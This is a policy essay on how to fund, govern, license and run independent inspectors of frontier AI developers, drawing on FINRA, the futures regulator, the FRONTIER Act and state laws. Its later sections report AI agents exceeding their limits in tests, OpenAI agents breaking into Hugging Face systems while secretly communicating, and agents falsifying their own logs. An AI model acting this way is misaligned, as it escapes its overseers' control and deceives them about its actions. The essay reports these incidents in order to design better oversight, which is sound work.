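The definition of revenue could greatly change these shares. Suppose C is a conglomerate with revenue of $400 billion, including $20 billion from AI. If the levy counted all its revenue, C would supply about three quarters of the budget. Counting only AI revenue would give C a reason to record income from its AI products elsewhere in the company, so the overseer would need to set the accounting rules and check the figures.

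Thomas proposes a levy on the companies that provide computing power, which would pass the cost on to their customers. This would spread the cost across the whole industry, including foreign developers that use American data centres. It would only partly dilute the developers' influence, because some of the largest providers, such as Google, also develop frontier models. Under his plan, the statute would set a minimum and a maximum levy as a percentage of spending on computing. The minimum is especially useful because it would prevent the industry or a hostile overseer from underfunding the inspector.

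### Separating standards, tools and testing

Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy go further in their July 2026 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations. They would put three functions in separate organisations with separate finances:

- Writing the specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only non-industry money could pay for this.
- Building the shared testing infrastructure. AI companies could fund it through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which produces benchmarks for AI systems.
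- Evaluating the models. Institutions with a record of public-interest work would do this, for instance the research organisation RAND for national security and the Center for Democracy & Technology for civil rights.

The paper also proposes that each developer sign one multiyear agreement covering both the funding it provides and access to its models, including unreleased ones, so that it could not quietly withdraw either.

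Paying for specifications without industry money looks affordable. Thirty specialists at $1 million each would cost $30 million a year, which a government or several foundations could provide. Finding money with no connection to AI would be harder. The paper rules out every dollar that an AI company generates, but many foundations own shares in technology companies, and governments tax them. A practical test would be whether the source of the money can reward or punish the people writing the specifications. General taxation passes that test for developers, although politicians could still cut the budget.

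The people writing the specifications would also need the developers' knowledge. They could take evidence from the companies' engineers in public without giving those engineers a vote.

Keeping the infrastructure separate would be harder, because the available tools influence what an inspector can measure. Developers that build the tools might also learn enough about the tests to prepare their models for them. In a *Lawfare Daily* podcast interview about the proposal (Klonick, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), Tabassi warns that a benchmark becomes a training target as soon as companies need to pass it. The developers could build the software that runs the tests while the evaluators write the questions and keep them secret.

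The proposal is weakest on who would pay the evaluators. It reserves non-industry money for the specifications, and developers would apparently help fund the rest. But in Gujarat the law had already set the pollution limits, and the cheating happened when auditors measured the pollution. If non-industry money is scarce, it may be better spent on evaluation than on the specifications.

The evaluators would also have to grow quickly. The paper acknowledges that no institution has evaluated frontier models at scale, and RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology would have to compete with developers for many of the same engineers. An August essay from the Cato Institute (2026) describes a looser division, with private standards bodies and accredited evaluators. This would require less new infrastructure, but developers could shop for a lenient evaluator unless someone else assigned them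 one.

### FINRA's board

Most proposals rely heavily on a board to keep the inspector independent, and Demis Hassabis's plan would give that board an independent majority. FINRA has long experience with such a board. Its predecessor agreed to a majority of non-industry governors after a price-fixing scandal among its members in the 1990s. According to Stoltmann and Edwards's *FINRA Governance Review*, the predecessor had known about the price-fixing for a substantial time and done nothing to protect the public.

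FINRA's by-law *Composition and Qualifications of the Board* requires 16 to 25 governors, with more public governors than industry ones. In 2024 the board had 13 public governors, 10 industry governors and the chief executive. It now has 11 public governors, and the number of other seats has not changed. The public governors still outnumber the industry governors, but they hold exactly half the seats and could not win a vote alone. The chair is an industry governor from the brokerage Raymond James.

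The definition of "public" is also fairly broad. Under FINRA's *ARTICLE I DEFINITIONS*, a person counts as an industry governor if they have worked for a broker in the past year. Once a year has passed, they can become a public governor if they have no "material business relationship" with a broker or a self-regulatory organisation. The current public governors include a former chief financial officer of one investment bank, a retired chief information officer of another, former regulators and a pension fund's lawyer.

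Stoltmann and Edwards argue that this lets the industry fill seats meant for the public, and note that the by-laws do not define "material". When they wrote, FINRA's chairman was the chief investment officer of an insurance company. He had joined the predecessor's board as an industry governor, and it later reclassified him as a public governor while he worked for the same company. He had served for about 14 years, although governors are supposed to leave after two three-year terms. Financial Planning's *FINRA board rife with conflicts of interest, new report finds* reports concerns about 5 of the 13 public governors at the time.

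The critics have an interest in the matter. Stoltmann was president of an association of lawyers who represent investors against brokers. The critics show that people with industry ties held public seats, but not that FINRA punished fewer brokers as a result. Their most worrying evidence is a 2012 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that the SEC had done little or nothing to oversee FINRA's governance. The SEC had checked whether the board had the right number of public governors, but had not examined their conflicts of interest.

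An AI statute should therefore define independence in more detail. A former employee may hold shares in a developer long after leaving. A board member might also work for a chip supplier, a major customer or an investor, or be married to a developer's executive. The statute could exclude all these people and require three years away from the industry instead of one.

Even then, as Duffy points out in the interview with Klonick and colleagues, people from outside an industry can share its interests. A state official might go easy on developers because the state depends on their jobs and taxes.

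### Appointing and dismissing the board

FINRA's member firms elect seven of the industry governors. The board appoints the other governors, including all the public ones, from candidates that its own committee nominates. A board can therefore keep choosing people who share its outlook for years. When FINRA was founded in 2007, the Massachusetts securities regulator suggested letting investor groups help choose the public governors. Consumer groups, universities and insurers could nominate candidates for the public seats on an AI inspector's board.

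Thomas would have developers elect the industry members together, instead of giving each developer a seat. Independent members would outnumber them by two or three, so the independents would keep their majority if one were absent. But a new independent member would need the support of a majority of the sitting independents and a majority of the industry members. He expects this rule to select people whom the industry respects. It would also let developers block anyone with a reputation for strictness, which seems to outweigh that benefit. Industry members could instead comment on candidates and leave the vote to the independents.

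Thomas argues that only the board should be able to remove its own members, because the president can now remove the heads of supposedly independent agencies at will. This would protect members from political pressure, but it would also deprive the overseer of a power that the Fifth Circuit mentioned when it distinguished FINRA from the horseracing authority. A reasonable compromise would be to let the overseer remove members only for specified misconduct, a limit that also applies to the SEC's power. The head of inspections needs protection too, perhaps a fixed term and a rule that the board cannot dismiss them early without the overseer's consent.

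### Hiring from the developers

The board will matter less if the inspector cannot hire competent staff. Nguyen says in the interview that developers hire the capable auditors and then ask why there are no credible outside ones. Many of the inspector's first employees will have to come from the companies it inspects.

Higher pay helps with recruitment but does not guarantee honesty. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, where higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. An inspector paid $1 million a year has more to lose by filing a false report, but only if someone might discover that it is false.

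Borrowing staff from developers is cheaper, and the risk depends on what the staff do. Thomas would put seconded engineers on the committees that draft rules, and the Council on Foreign Relations paper would have them build testing tools. Neither role requires them to inspect their employer or its rivals, and they should not, because they expect to return to their old jobs and could take a competitor's secrets back with them.

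Permanent inspectors should sell any shares they hold in developers. Shares in a private company can be hard to sell, and an inspector who still held some would have to stay away from that company and its competitors. With six developers, this could exclude the inspector from nearly all the work. It might be better to place the shares with a trustee who must sell them at the first opportunity, and to let the inspector do only research until then.

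Future jobs can influence an inspector as much as past ones. The FRONTIER Act has conflict rules for the private assessors it would license. A simple rule for industry inspectors would bar them for one year from joining any developer they had inspected in the previous two years. The ban should be in the statute because several developers are based in California, which generally refuses to enforce contracts that stop people from taking a new job.

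A longer or wider ban would discourage good applicants, because an engineer who left might find nowhere else in the field to work. The industry body could pay former inspectors during the ban. If 15 of its 100 inspectors left each year and each received half their salary for a year, this would cost $7.5 million, less than 4 percent of the $200 million budget.

In the longer run, the inspector needs people who never worked for a developer. The Council on Foreign Relations paper suggests scholarships for students who agree to serve as evaluators, along with careers stable enough to keep them. Training those students will take years, and until then the overseer should know which developer each inspector worked for and keep that inspector off the company's inspections.

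## Registering developers and licensing inspectors

An inspection system needs two registers, one of developers and one of the people or organisations allowed to inspect them. The overseer needs the first to know which companies inspectors should visit, and the second to keep inspectors away from their former employers. Developers may try to avoid registration because it brings costs and scrutiny. Inspectors will want to register because it brings them work, so the overseer must guard against admitting someone incompetent or biased.

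### What each register needs

The table below sets out a reasonable design for both.

| | Developers | Inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Entry test | Crossing a threshold of computing power or spending | Proof of competence, independence and good security |
| Information filed | Owners, responsible managers, models, location of the model weights | Methods, funding, clients, staff and their past employers |
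| Renewal | Every year, and after any change of ownership | Every two years, with a fresh check of the methods |
| Removal | The developer gives up frontier work, or the overseer strikes it off for a serious breach | The inspector loses its independence, files a false report or falls behind the technology |
| Effect of removal | Development and release stop, but security duties continue | New inspections stop, and the overseer decides whether old ones still count |

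A developer's legal duties should begin when it crosses the threshold, whether or not it has registered. Otherwise it could avoid inspection by never registering. Developers know their spending and computing use long before any official does, so a statute could also require them to give notice at 80 percent of the threshold.

Removing a developer is harder than removing a broker. A broker that loses its registration can transfer its customers to another firm, but a developer still has its model weights, which its staff could run and a thief could copy. Some of its customers, such as hospitals, may also need time to switch to another model. The developer should therefore remain open to inspection until it has deleted the weights or transferred them to a registered company.

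The overseer should license inspectors itself, even if an industry body keeps the list of developers. An industry body that both employed and licensed inspectors would be judging its own staff, and it could use the licences to keep out competing assessors.

### How futures brokers register

American futures markets have used delegated registration for four decades. In a futures contract, two parties agree now on the price of a later trade. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is the public regulator, and the National Futures Association (NFA) is the industry's self-regulatory organisation. In 1984 the CFTC delegated to the NFA the registration of futures commission merchants, the brokers that handle customers' orders and money. The CFTC's *Performance of Registration Functions by National Futures Association* (2012) extended the delegation to swap dealers, which trade another kind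 of financial contract. The NFA now performs the CFTC's registration functions unless the CFTC provides otherwise, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

A firm applies to the NFA and names its owners and managers, who normally submit fingerprints. The NFA checks for a disqualifying history, such as a fraud conviction. The firm must review its entry each year, and failure to do so within 30 days counts as a request to withdraw. A broker without registration cannot legally handle customers' orders. An NFA by-law also bars members from doing customer business with a non-member that should be registered, so other firms help to enforce the register. An AI law could similarly forbid data centres to rent large amounts of computing power to an unregistered frontier developer.

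The CFTC kept considerable power. Under the 2003 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations, the delegation lasts only "until such time as" the CFTC "orders otherwise", so the agency can take the work back without a new statute. The CFTC can also perform any delegated function while the delegation is in force. It can deny, suspend, condition or restrict a registration by its own order in any case it chooses, after notice and a hearing.

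Firms can also ask the CFTC to review the NFA's decisions. The eCFR's *Rules Relating to Review of National Futures Association Decisions* cover disciplinary actions, refusals of membership, registration actions and "member responsibility actions", which are emergency restrictions on a member. Like the SEC's reviews of FINRA's decisions, these reviews do little to correct leniency. If the NFA admits a firm that it should have refused, the CFTC has to notice the mistake and use its own powers.

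Because there are so few frontier developers to register, the terms of the CFTC's delegation are more useful to copy than the delegation itself. The most useful terms let the overseer act alongside the private body and end the arrangement by order. The CFTC also delegated gradually, handing over registration of swap dealers 28 years after that of futures commission merchants.

### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

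Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. The bill would create a federal register of developers and a licensing system for assessors. The Commerce Department would run both through a new Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the commerce secretary would appoint.

The bill sorts companies into three tiers:

- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.
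- A large frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous 36 months.
- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the same period.

A company must meet both the revenue test and the spending test, and both tests include its affiliates. Companies in the higher tiers also have all the duties of the lower tiers. In a statement from Representative Obernolte's office, the sponsors argue that tying the rules to heavy spending spares smaller companies unnecessary red tape.

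Three invented companies, Alder, Birch and Cedar, show how this would work. Each has trained a model above the computing threshold. The last row of the table uses the test in Illinois's new law, which covers frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | Alder | Birch | Cedar |
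|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, last 36 months | $40 million | $2.4 billion | $60 billion |
| AI development spending, last 36 months | $3 billion | $6 billion | $45 billion |
| Revenue, last year | $25 million | $1.1 billion | $30 billion |
| Tier under the bill | Frontier | Large | Very large |
| Must report on new models and serious incidents | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Must register, publish a safety framework and have a yearly audit | No | Yes | Yes |
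| Must hire a licensed assessor | No | No | Yes |
| Must have a yearly audit in Illinois | No | Yes | Yes |

Alder has spent three times the amount needed for the large tier but fails the revenue test because it has almost nothing to sell. It would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours and publish a report on any model it released. If it used its models only internally, it would publish nothing and nobody would inspect it. A well-funded laboratory could stay in this position for years while building something dangerous. Congress could fix this by dropping the revenue test for the large tier.

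The bill lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing power. If a dangerous model one day needs fewer than 10^26 operations, its developer will be outside the system until Congress passes another law.

### The federal register of developers

Under the bill, a large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. This duty would start a year after enactment or 90 days after the developer first qualified, whichever was later. For example, if the 90-day deadline applied and Birch first qualified on 1 March, it would have until 30 May.

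The statement would give the company's names, offices and three contacts. A privately held developer would list everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded one would list only owners of 50 percent or more. The company would renew the statement every year, or sooner if it transferred ownership of a model or the information changed materially. Commerce would publish the list of companies and charge them fees to cover the cost.

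This is closer to a notification system than to the NFA's register. The NFA can refuse an applicant with a disqualifying record, but the bill sets no test of whether a developer's owners or managers are fit to run it. It also does not expressly let Commerce refuse a statement or remove a company from the register. The government would learn who controls each developer but would need another power to act on that information.

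The penalty for having no current statement would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. Birch spends an average of $2 billion a year on AI development, so the fine would add less than 0.2 percent to its costs. The attorney general could also ask a court for an injunction, which would be a much greater threat to Birch.

### Auditors and licensed assessors

Under the bill, every large developer would hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A very large developer would also hire an independent verification organisation to judge whether the framework and the company's other safeguards were good enough.

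Both checks matter because a developer can follow a framework that is too permissive. Suppose the framework lets an agent exceed its limits in up to 5 of 100 test runs. The overstepping agent did so in 3, so an auditor would report that the developer had followed its framework, but a verification organisation could report that 5 was too many to allow.

The yearly auditor would not need a licence. The developer could choose anyone with demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Neither could have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay could not depend on the result.

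A verification organisation would need a licence from the Under Secretary. It would apply with a plan describing its tests, its methods for keeping them up to date, its procedure for recommending and checking corrections, its subcontractors and the qualifications of its staff. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

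The private organisation would then judge whether a developer had reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks. It might have to weigh a model's value to medical research against the chance that the model helps someone make a biological weapon. A public authority should make that kind of choice, even though Commerce would approve the organisation's methods and set minimum requirements for its work.

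The grounds for revoking a licence are better designed. Commerce would have to revoke the licence of an organisation that had misled it, lost its independence, failed in its duties or let its methods become obsolete. An organisation would also lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives assessors a reason to report problems. But inadequate safeguards may come to light only after an accident, and the bill sets no expiry date that would force a regular review of each licence.

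Revocation would matter more because the bill makes it very hard to sue a licensed organisation over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and only with clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. A company that lost $1 billion because of a careless assessment would have no claim against the assessor.

The bill's rules on conflicts of interest do not solve the main problem from credit ratings and the Gujarat audits, because developers would still choose their assessors. Commerce would require verification organisations to disclose their funding and check their staff and leaders for conflicts, but the bill does not pool the fees or assign assessors by lottery. The bill avoids much of the constitutional trouble over private enforcement, because verification organisations could only report problems and refer cases. Courts and officials would impose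 penalties and issue orders.

### Emergency orders

If a verification organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping to make a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

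The secretary could begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have to hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. A provisional order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

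Except on constitutional grounds, a developer could not challenge an order in court until it became final, so it could be out of business for 45 days before a judge looked at the case. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

The bill would give this power to the commerce secretary, who has already stopped a developer by imposing the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic. A final order would need written reasons, and no federal official, including the president, could use any other procedure to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. An official could still avoid the procedure by claiming a different reason, such as foreign policy.

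The threshold for an order is so high that an agent that exceeds its limits in 3 of 100 tests without hurting anyone would almost certainly not meet it. A verification organisation could recommend a correction, and the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do. But this part of the bill penalises developers only for failing to hire an assessor, give it access or answer its reports. A developer that answered every report on time but changed very little might not break any rule, unless Commerce's regulations made the correction compulsory.

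Fathom, a non-profit organisation that promotes independent verification, wants the government to have powers to intervene earlier. It otherwise supports the bill and praises the licensing of competing assessors and the power to revoke their licences. Its request is reasonable, and Congress could meet it by letting the Under Secretary order a specific correction by a fixed date once an assessor had reported a serious weakness, without a finding that a catastrophe was imminent. For the overstepping agent, the correction might be tighter permissions before release.

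### Whether there would be enough assessors

Some critics object that a few licensed assessors would become a bottleneck, and the Amuse on X newsletter compares them to three bridge inspectors. A shortage is likely, because the bill requires assessors to be independent of the industry that employs most of the experts.

Under the bill, a shortage of assessors would not by itself delay a release, because a developer would not need an assessor's approval before releasing a model. The assessor would work with the company continuously and report at least every six months. This makes the comparison with bridges less convincing, since a bridge may have to stay closed until someone inspects it. The objection would be much stronger against a system that required a certificate before each release.

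A shortage of verification organisations could still leave some developers with no one to hire. The duty to hire one would begin a year after Commerce first licensed an organisation "with capacity to accept an engagement". If that organisation had room for only one client, the year would apparently start for every very large developer. With six such developers and no further licences, five would be unable to comply, and each could face penalties of up to $1 million a day. It would be fairer to start each developer's year only when a licensed organisation had room for it.

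A shortage of assessors would also weaken the threat of revocation. If three organisations each assessed two developers and had no spare staff, revoking one licence would leave two developers without an assessor. Commerce might therefore let a poor assessor keep its licence. A public team, perhaps at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could temporarily assess those two developers instead.

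The bill includes measures to address a possible shortage of assessors. Assessors could subcontract specialist work while remaining responsible for it, and the protection from lawsuits should make it easier to enter the market. The Government Accountability Office would report every year on how many licensed organisations existed, how independent they were and whether they could meet demand, which would identify a shortage but not train more assessors.

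### California and Illinois

States have already enacted weaker versions of both registers. California's governor signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), and AB 1405 became law the same day.

SB 813 creates an official status for the better-qualified assessors. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for designating verification organisations. Applicants will submit their qualifications, tests and methods. The agency must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Designated organisations must report each year on their methods and on relevant changes to their funding.

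The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of problems such as false statements and poor cybersecurity. The enacted text sets no fixed term for a designation, although an earlier draft had a renewable three-year term.

No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the benefit of doing so shrank as the bill moved through the legislature. An early draft gave developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft gave them only a presumption of reasonable care, which a plaintiff could rebut. Under the final text, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case. This is sensible while the tests remain unproven, but it gives developers little reason to pay for an assessment. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists Fathom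 as the bill's source, so Fathom has helped shape this approach as well as supporting the federal one.

AB 1405 creates a basic register of auditors. From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out an audit of the internal controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law must first register, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Auditors must file their contact details, certifications, procedures and a description of their services of no more than 500 words. They must also pay a yearly fee and report important changes within 90 days. The act requires auditors to use competent staff but does not require them to pass an examination to register.

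The public will be able to report misconduct, and the agency can investigate. It can remove an auditor for breaking the act after giving written notice and a chance to correct or contest the violation. A removed auditor could no longer legally sell these audits. The agency refers complaints about accountants to the state's accountancy board instead.

The act's conflict rules have a gap, because auditors can negotiate a job with the company as soon as they finish their part in the audit. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature removed that ban. The rules do bar auditors from examining their own work, and generally from auditing a subject for which they were materially responsible at the same company in the previous 12 months. The audit report goes to the company, and the act does not require anyone to send the state a copy.

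Illinois has taken the opposite approach. SB 315 makes audits compulsory but does not license the auditors. Large developers must have a yearly audit from 1 January 2028, or 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. Neither California nor New York has such a requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must be competent and independent and, according to DLA Piper (2026), must have access to all necessary materials. The audit examines whether the developer has complied with its own framework. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, that framework must also cover the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the measures against them, but the developer decides how to do this.

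Illinois also requires developers to register with the state. According to Wilson Sonsini, only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to a summary by the technology supplier Carahsoft.

| Law or bill | Who recognises the assessor | Who must hire one | What the developer gets | What power the government keeps |
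|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, verification | Commerce, by licence | Very large developers | Compliance with the duty | Revoke licences, order extra assessments, restrict dangerous models |
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency, by designation | Nobody | Evidence that may help in court | Suspend or end a designation |
| California AB 1405 | The same agency, by registration | Nobody, but a covered audit needs a registered auditor | An audit report, without state endorsement | Investigate, remove an auditor, refer a case for enforcement |
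| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody; the act sets the qualifications | Large developers | Compliance with the duty | Seek penalties in court |

The California and Illinois laws together contain most of a working system, but each state has only part of it. California will check assessors but does not require developers to use them. Illinois does require developers to use assessors, but no public body has approved those assessors. Virginia may add another version, since DLA Piper reports that the state's SB 384 orders a study of verification organisations.

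### What federal law would replace

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside audits and assessments, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and regulate companies that use AI.

Illinois's audit duty is the most obvious target, though the word "new" leaves some doubt because it could mean any duty beyond the federal ones or only a duty created after the federal act. California's two laws have a better chance of surviving, since SB 813 is voluntary and AB 1405 mainly regulates auditors.

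If the bill displaced the Illinois audit, Birch would have a similar federal audit instead. But if Birch had spent only $800 million on AI development in 36 months, it would fall below the federal large tier and lose its only compulsory audit, despite revenue of $1.1 billion last year. Congress could avoid this by letting states audit developers that the federal system does not.

OpenAI has given the bill partial support. Large developers would gain from one set of national rules and from the limits on emergency action by other officials. They would give up less than it may seem, since they would still choose their own assessors.

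The House sent the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee and its Science, Space, and Technology Committee on the day it was introduced. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action as of 9 September. If the bill has not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

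## Inspecting a developer and issuing a certificate

Even a licensed inspector will learn little if the developer controls what the inspector sees. The developer could supply the wrong version of a model or choose which employees the inspector may interview. It could also argue over the draft report until the model is already on sale.

The case of the overstepping agent shows how an inspection might run. In the timetable below, day 0 is still the day the inspector finds the 3 failures, which is 30 days before the planned release. The inspection starts 20 days before day 0. All the dates are invented.

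| Day | Step | A sensible choice |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | Notice | Announce the tests but not the visits to examine records |
| −20 to −15 | Access to models and records | Examine the version planned for release and the models staff use internally |
| −15 to −5 | Interviews | The inspector picks the employees and meets them alone |
| −10 to 0 | Capability and safeguard tests | Run secret tasks in an isolated environment |
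| −10 to 0 | Review of internal use and incidents | Start from the full incident log |
| 0 | First report to the overseer | Send the 3 failures the same day |
| 5 | Draft findings | Send the draft to the developer and the overseer together |
| 10 | The developer's reply | Correct errors of fact and propose a fix |
| 11 to 20 | Retest | Use new tasks |
| 22 | Decision and full report | Issue, limit or refuse the certificate |

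### Embedded evaluators

The best evidence on how these steps would work comes from voluntary arrangements such as embedded evaluation, in which outside researchers work inside a developer for weeks or months. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to give such evaluators access comparable to an employee's.

The six outside researchers Anthropic admitted in October come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing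 the redacted content. Other evaluators have less favorable terms. For example, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio needs Anthropic's permission to publish.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information is commercially sensitive or would help malicious actors, so evaluators read it and give the public their conclusions. Anthropic also wants evaluators to be independent, for example by holding no shares in the developer. Its arrangement with the consultancy Accenture is weaker on this point. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation and that the two companies already run a joint business group.

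OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Staff from the laboratory Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers.

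This work is useful, but it involves less access than an employee has. The newsletter author thezvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An industry inspector would spend much of its time checking this.

### METR's investigation in August

An earlier inquiry at OpenAI shows in more detail what outsiders can learn. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour.

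OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, then asked them back twice, for six days in all. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated were communicating and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which nobody could have learned by testing a finished model from outside.

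OpenAI also set the limits of the inquiry. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and whether the company's own investigation and planned repairs were adequate. Agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, was also out of scope.

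The researchers had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and they say the agents were often unreliable. An inspector with six days would face the same problem at any large developer, and would need either more time or a well-tested method for choosing which records people will read.

### Giving notice

An inspector has to announce its tests, because the developer's engineers must provide computing power and connect the model. It can arrive unannounced to examine staff vetting, changes to models and alerts from safety monitors. Given the Fifth Circuit's ruling, the overseer would be wise to approve both kinds of visit beforehand.

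A developer with 20 days' notice could tidy its files or suspend a risky internal project until the inspectors leave. The notice should therefore require the developer to start preserving all its records that day, and the inspector should ask for records from the previous six months.

Embedded inspectors largely avoid this problem because they are already in the building. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. But inspectors who share an office with the same engineers for years may become reluctant to criticise them, so rotating embedded inspectors would matter more than rotating those who only visit.

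### Choosing the model and the place

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, but Greenblatt estimates this model accounted for only about 5 percent of the activity in the July attack. A model OpenAI used internally was responsible for most of it.

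The inspector should examine the internal models as well as the version planned for release. It also needs a version without the usual safeguards, to find out what the model could do if they failed. In its June evaluation, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

A developer could get around this step by supplying a safer model than the one it releases, or by changing the model after the tests. To detect either, the inspector would compare cryptographic hashes of the tested and released models. A hash is a short code calculated from a model's weights, and changing even one weight almost certainly changes the code. The inspector would also record the agent's instructions, tools and permissions, which can alter its behaviour even if the weights stay the same.

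METR ran its June tests remotely, through the kind of connection customers' software uses. Remote testing is cheap, but the developer can easily recognise the inspector's requests and could apply different settings to them. On-site work gives better access to code and records. In a pilot at OpenAI that ended in August, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood had an escort on site and used OpenAI devices that never left the premises, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. These precautions protect trade secrets, but an inspector who takes notes on the developer's laptop must assume the developer can read them. A locked room at the developer's site, with the inspector's own computers, would protect both sides.

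### Checking the records

If the developer selects the records, the inspector sees only what the developer finds and chooses to show. OpenAI's first set of transcripts had gaps. After the researchers noted the gaps, OpenAI supplied a fuller set for the third visit, but a small fraction of the relevant activity was still missing. An inspector with legal powers could search the original logs itself and draw a random sample.

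AI agents can also falsify records. In more than 7 percent of the transcripts, agents had made the log misrepresent what had happened. Greenblatt describes the cases the team saw as easy to notice, and the team found no sign that agents had altered the original logs afterwards. Still, an inspector should compare an agent's log with a second record that the agent cannot access, such as the network traffic from its computer.

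### Interviewing staff

Employees can tell an inspector which records to ask for. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots.

Under the November agreements, OpenAI approves in advance which employees may talk to Apollo Research. If anyone else approaches the evaluators, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. None of the four organisations can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

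OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. These points are reasonable for a pilot, but an employee who knows about a hidden problem may not want evaluators to ask to speak to them. OpenAI had also recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately in an outside collaboration, and thezvi suggests that this could discourage others from talking.

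Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews. A statute could go further by letting the inspector choose whom to interview, giving every employee a confidential way to contact the inspector, and prohibiting retaliation. The inspector should also interview some employees at random, so that managers cannot work out who complained.

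### Testing capabilities and safeguards

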